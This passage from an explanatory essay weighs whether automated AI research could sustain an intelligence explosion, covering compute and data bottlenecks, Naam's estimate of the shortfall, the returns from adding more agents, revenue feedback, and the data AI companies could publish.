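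In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used differences in the relative prices of researchers and chips to try to find out which row is right. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the final training runs do. If methods that work in small tests often fail in large models, researchers need more computing power to check each idea. But clever researchers can get much more out of the same chips if small tests are reliable.

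Companies can buy more chips, but those come from outside the feedback loop, and shortages of power and capital, along with local opposition, may slow companies down. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data could be another bottleneck. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text and practice problems for reinforcement learning. Filtering can probably bring only a one-time gain, but AI can help make practice problems. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why this works best in mathematics and coding, where an AI can generate many problems and keep only those with verified answers. In other fields, progress may depend on finding ways for models to learn from far fewer examples.

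### Algorithms that need large training runs

The calibration assumes that better algorithms help models of every size equally. Gundlach and colleagues found that large models have benefited more. If so, part of what looks like algorithmic progress happened only because companies were also increasing training compute, and that part might stop if compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula,

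capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In this formula capability is a simple quantity, not an ECI score. If T is 100 and A is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but doubling it again adds nothing until the company has more computing power. AI researchers working with fixed chips would soon run out of useful improvements.

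The past may be a poor guide here, because companies had little reason to look for algorithms suited to small training runs while they could keep doing larger ones. A company with a fixed amount of computing power, or an AI told to improve itself within that limit, would look for different methods. University researchers already do this to some extent, because they have few chips. This argument weakens the objection, but nobody has shown how fast such research could go.

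### Spurts and narrow skills

Even if the product rises above 1, it might not stay there. Some parts of model development have limited room to improve. If a company's code uses half of what its chips can do, for example, AI can at most double that efficiency. Easy improvements may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty, in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), expect agents to find them mostly in prompts and the software around a model, and to do worse at pretraining, where it is expensive to test whether a change works at full scale. The product could therefore exceed 1 for a few months without leading to much further acceleration.

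An acceleration could also last but stay narrow, since the feedback depends only on the skills that improve algorithms. But those skills could lead to broader ones. For example, an AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that lets models learn new jobs from a few examples.

### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

Ramez Naam, the critic of task-length charts, thinks the feedback is much weaker. In a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, he estimated it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but doubts this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

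In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam calls the estimate a "tentative calibration" of the feedback through software alone. He bases his case on diminishing returns at each step. Per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Longer training and longer reasoning also bring smaller and smaller gains.

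Cunningham and colleagues' condition can give a similar shortfall. If researchers' work counts for a third of research effort, the product is 0.19 with a 4-fold productivity gain and 0.09 with a 2-fold gain. To sustain itself, the feedback would need to be about 5 times as strong in the first case and 11 times as strong in the second. The gap between the two published estimates could therefore come largely from how much weight each gives to researchers' time, though Naam may have reached his figure differently.

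OpenAI's experiment counts are weak evidence of how large any shortfall is, because experiments differ in value and their number depends on chip supply. Smith also lists Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That was a fair reading of the public scores in September, but the November record and METR's report have weakened it.

Smith also summarises the opposite case, made by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI has excelled at, because researchers can check results and much of the work is persistently combining known ideas. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. An automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

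In the model above, 50 times as much thinking would raise research effort about 16-fold if computing power is easy to replace, but would less than double it if computing power is hard to replace. The comparison with mathematics also fits some research better than the rest, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while checking a new pretraining method may take a large training run.

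In a follow-up, Naam questions how much is gained by running more agents at once. He found that adding agents often speeds up work a lot but helps much less with solving harder problems, where the gains may grow only logarithmically. Logarithmic gains would be too slow to sustain an acceleration. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of agents but makes the next doubling take 20% more work. The table compares how long each doubling takes in two cases. In the first, output doubles each time the number of agents doubles. In the second, it rises by only a tenth of its starting level each time.

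| Doubling of efficiency | Work needed | Months if output doubles each time | Months if output rises by a tenth of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 12.0 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Third | 14.4 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Fourth | 17.3 | 0.22 | 1.33 |

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume something closer to the third column. Naam notes that in Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assumes twice as many researchers improve software about 2.6 times as fast. Interconnects similarly objects that adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste. But the experiments Naam relies on tested today's agents, and he acknowledges that the data are limited. Better ways of dividing the work could change the result.

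### Large effects from weaker feedback

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum in which the feedback strength is 0.7, below the threshold of 1. In that calculation, fully automating AI research would produce 3.5 years of progress in the first year, with no extra computing power. The sudden addition of so much research labour causes a burst of progress, which then fades.

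Revenue could also strengthen the feedback, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how an economic loop like this can combine with the technological one to produce explosive growth even when research has diminishing returns.

A rough calculation suggests that revenue could add substantially to the feedback. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If all of that growth came from the 14 ECI points gained each year, each point would add about 8% to revenue. If companies spent the extra money on training compute, this would add 0.08 × 6.5, or about 0.5, to the feedback. With the 0.56 from the original calibration, the total would be just over 1.

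That is a generous estimate, because revenue also grows as customers get used to AI, and investors pay for much of what companies spend. New data centres also take a long time to build. Progress that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining in the sense used here. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if the feedback through software is too weak, AI could still accelerate progress by designing better chips, and later by automating the factories that make them.

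Passing the threshold would not necessarily lead to an explosion either. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite by a finite date. For that to happen, the time each round of improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of rounds would fit into 30 months. But if every round takes at least a month, because a model has to be trained and tested, an unlimited number of rounds would not fit into any finite period.

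### Data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data that would narrow these uncertainties. The table pairs each of the main requests with the unknowns the data would help settle.

| What companies could publish | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models released since 2024 | Whether algorithmic efficiency grows nearer 3-fold or 10-fold a year |
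| Research staff by role and seniority, total research spending, and how input prices have changed | How fast research effort grows, and so the return to research |
| Spending on AI agents used in research | How much of research effort AI supplies |
| A randomised trial giving researchers more and less capable models | How much each ECI point adds to research |
| AI's results on real training problems, alone and with people | Which research tasks still need people |
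| Computing power used for experiments, by field and over time | Whether experiments are becoming a bottleneck |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Whether algorithmic progress would continue without larger training runs |
| Revenue, and how financing costs respond to better models | How much the economic loop adds |

The trial with different models would be the most useful, because it would measure the weakest link directly. A comparison between AI and no AI shows only how much AI has helped in total, while whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on how much the next improvement will add.

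A company could test whether thinking can replace computing power by randomly varying how many people and chips each team gets. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the question matters enough to justify such tests, since an explosion could concentrate economic and military power in a few companies or countries. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people. They also suggest an even cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

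A survey that asks managers only about doubling might not help much. In the table on thinking and computing power, doubling the thinking raises research effort 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold, depending on the row, and few managers could judge their team's progress that precisely. A tenfold increase raises it 1.8-fold to 4.3-fold, so asking about ten times as many researchers would be more informative, though managers have less experience to base their answers on.
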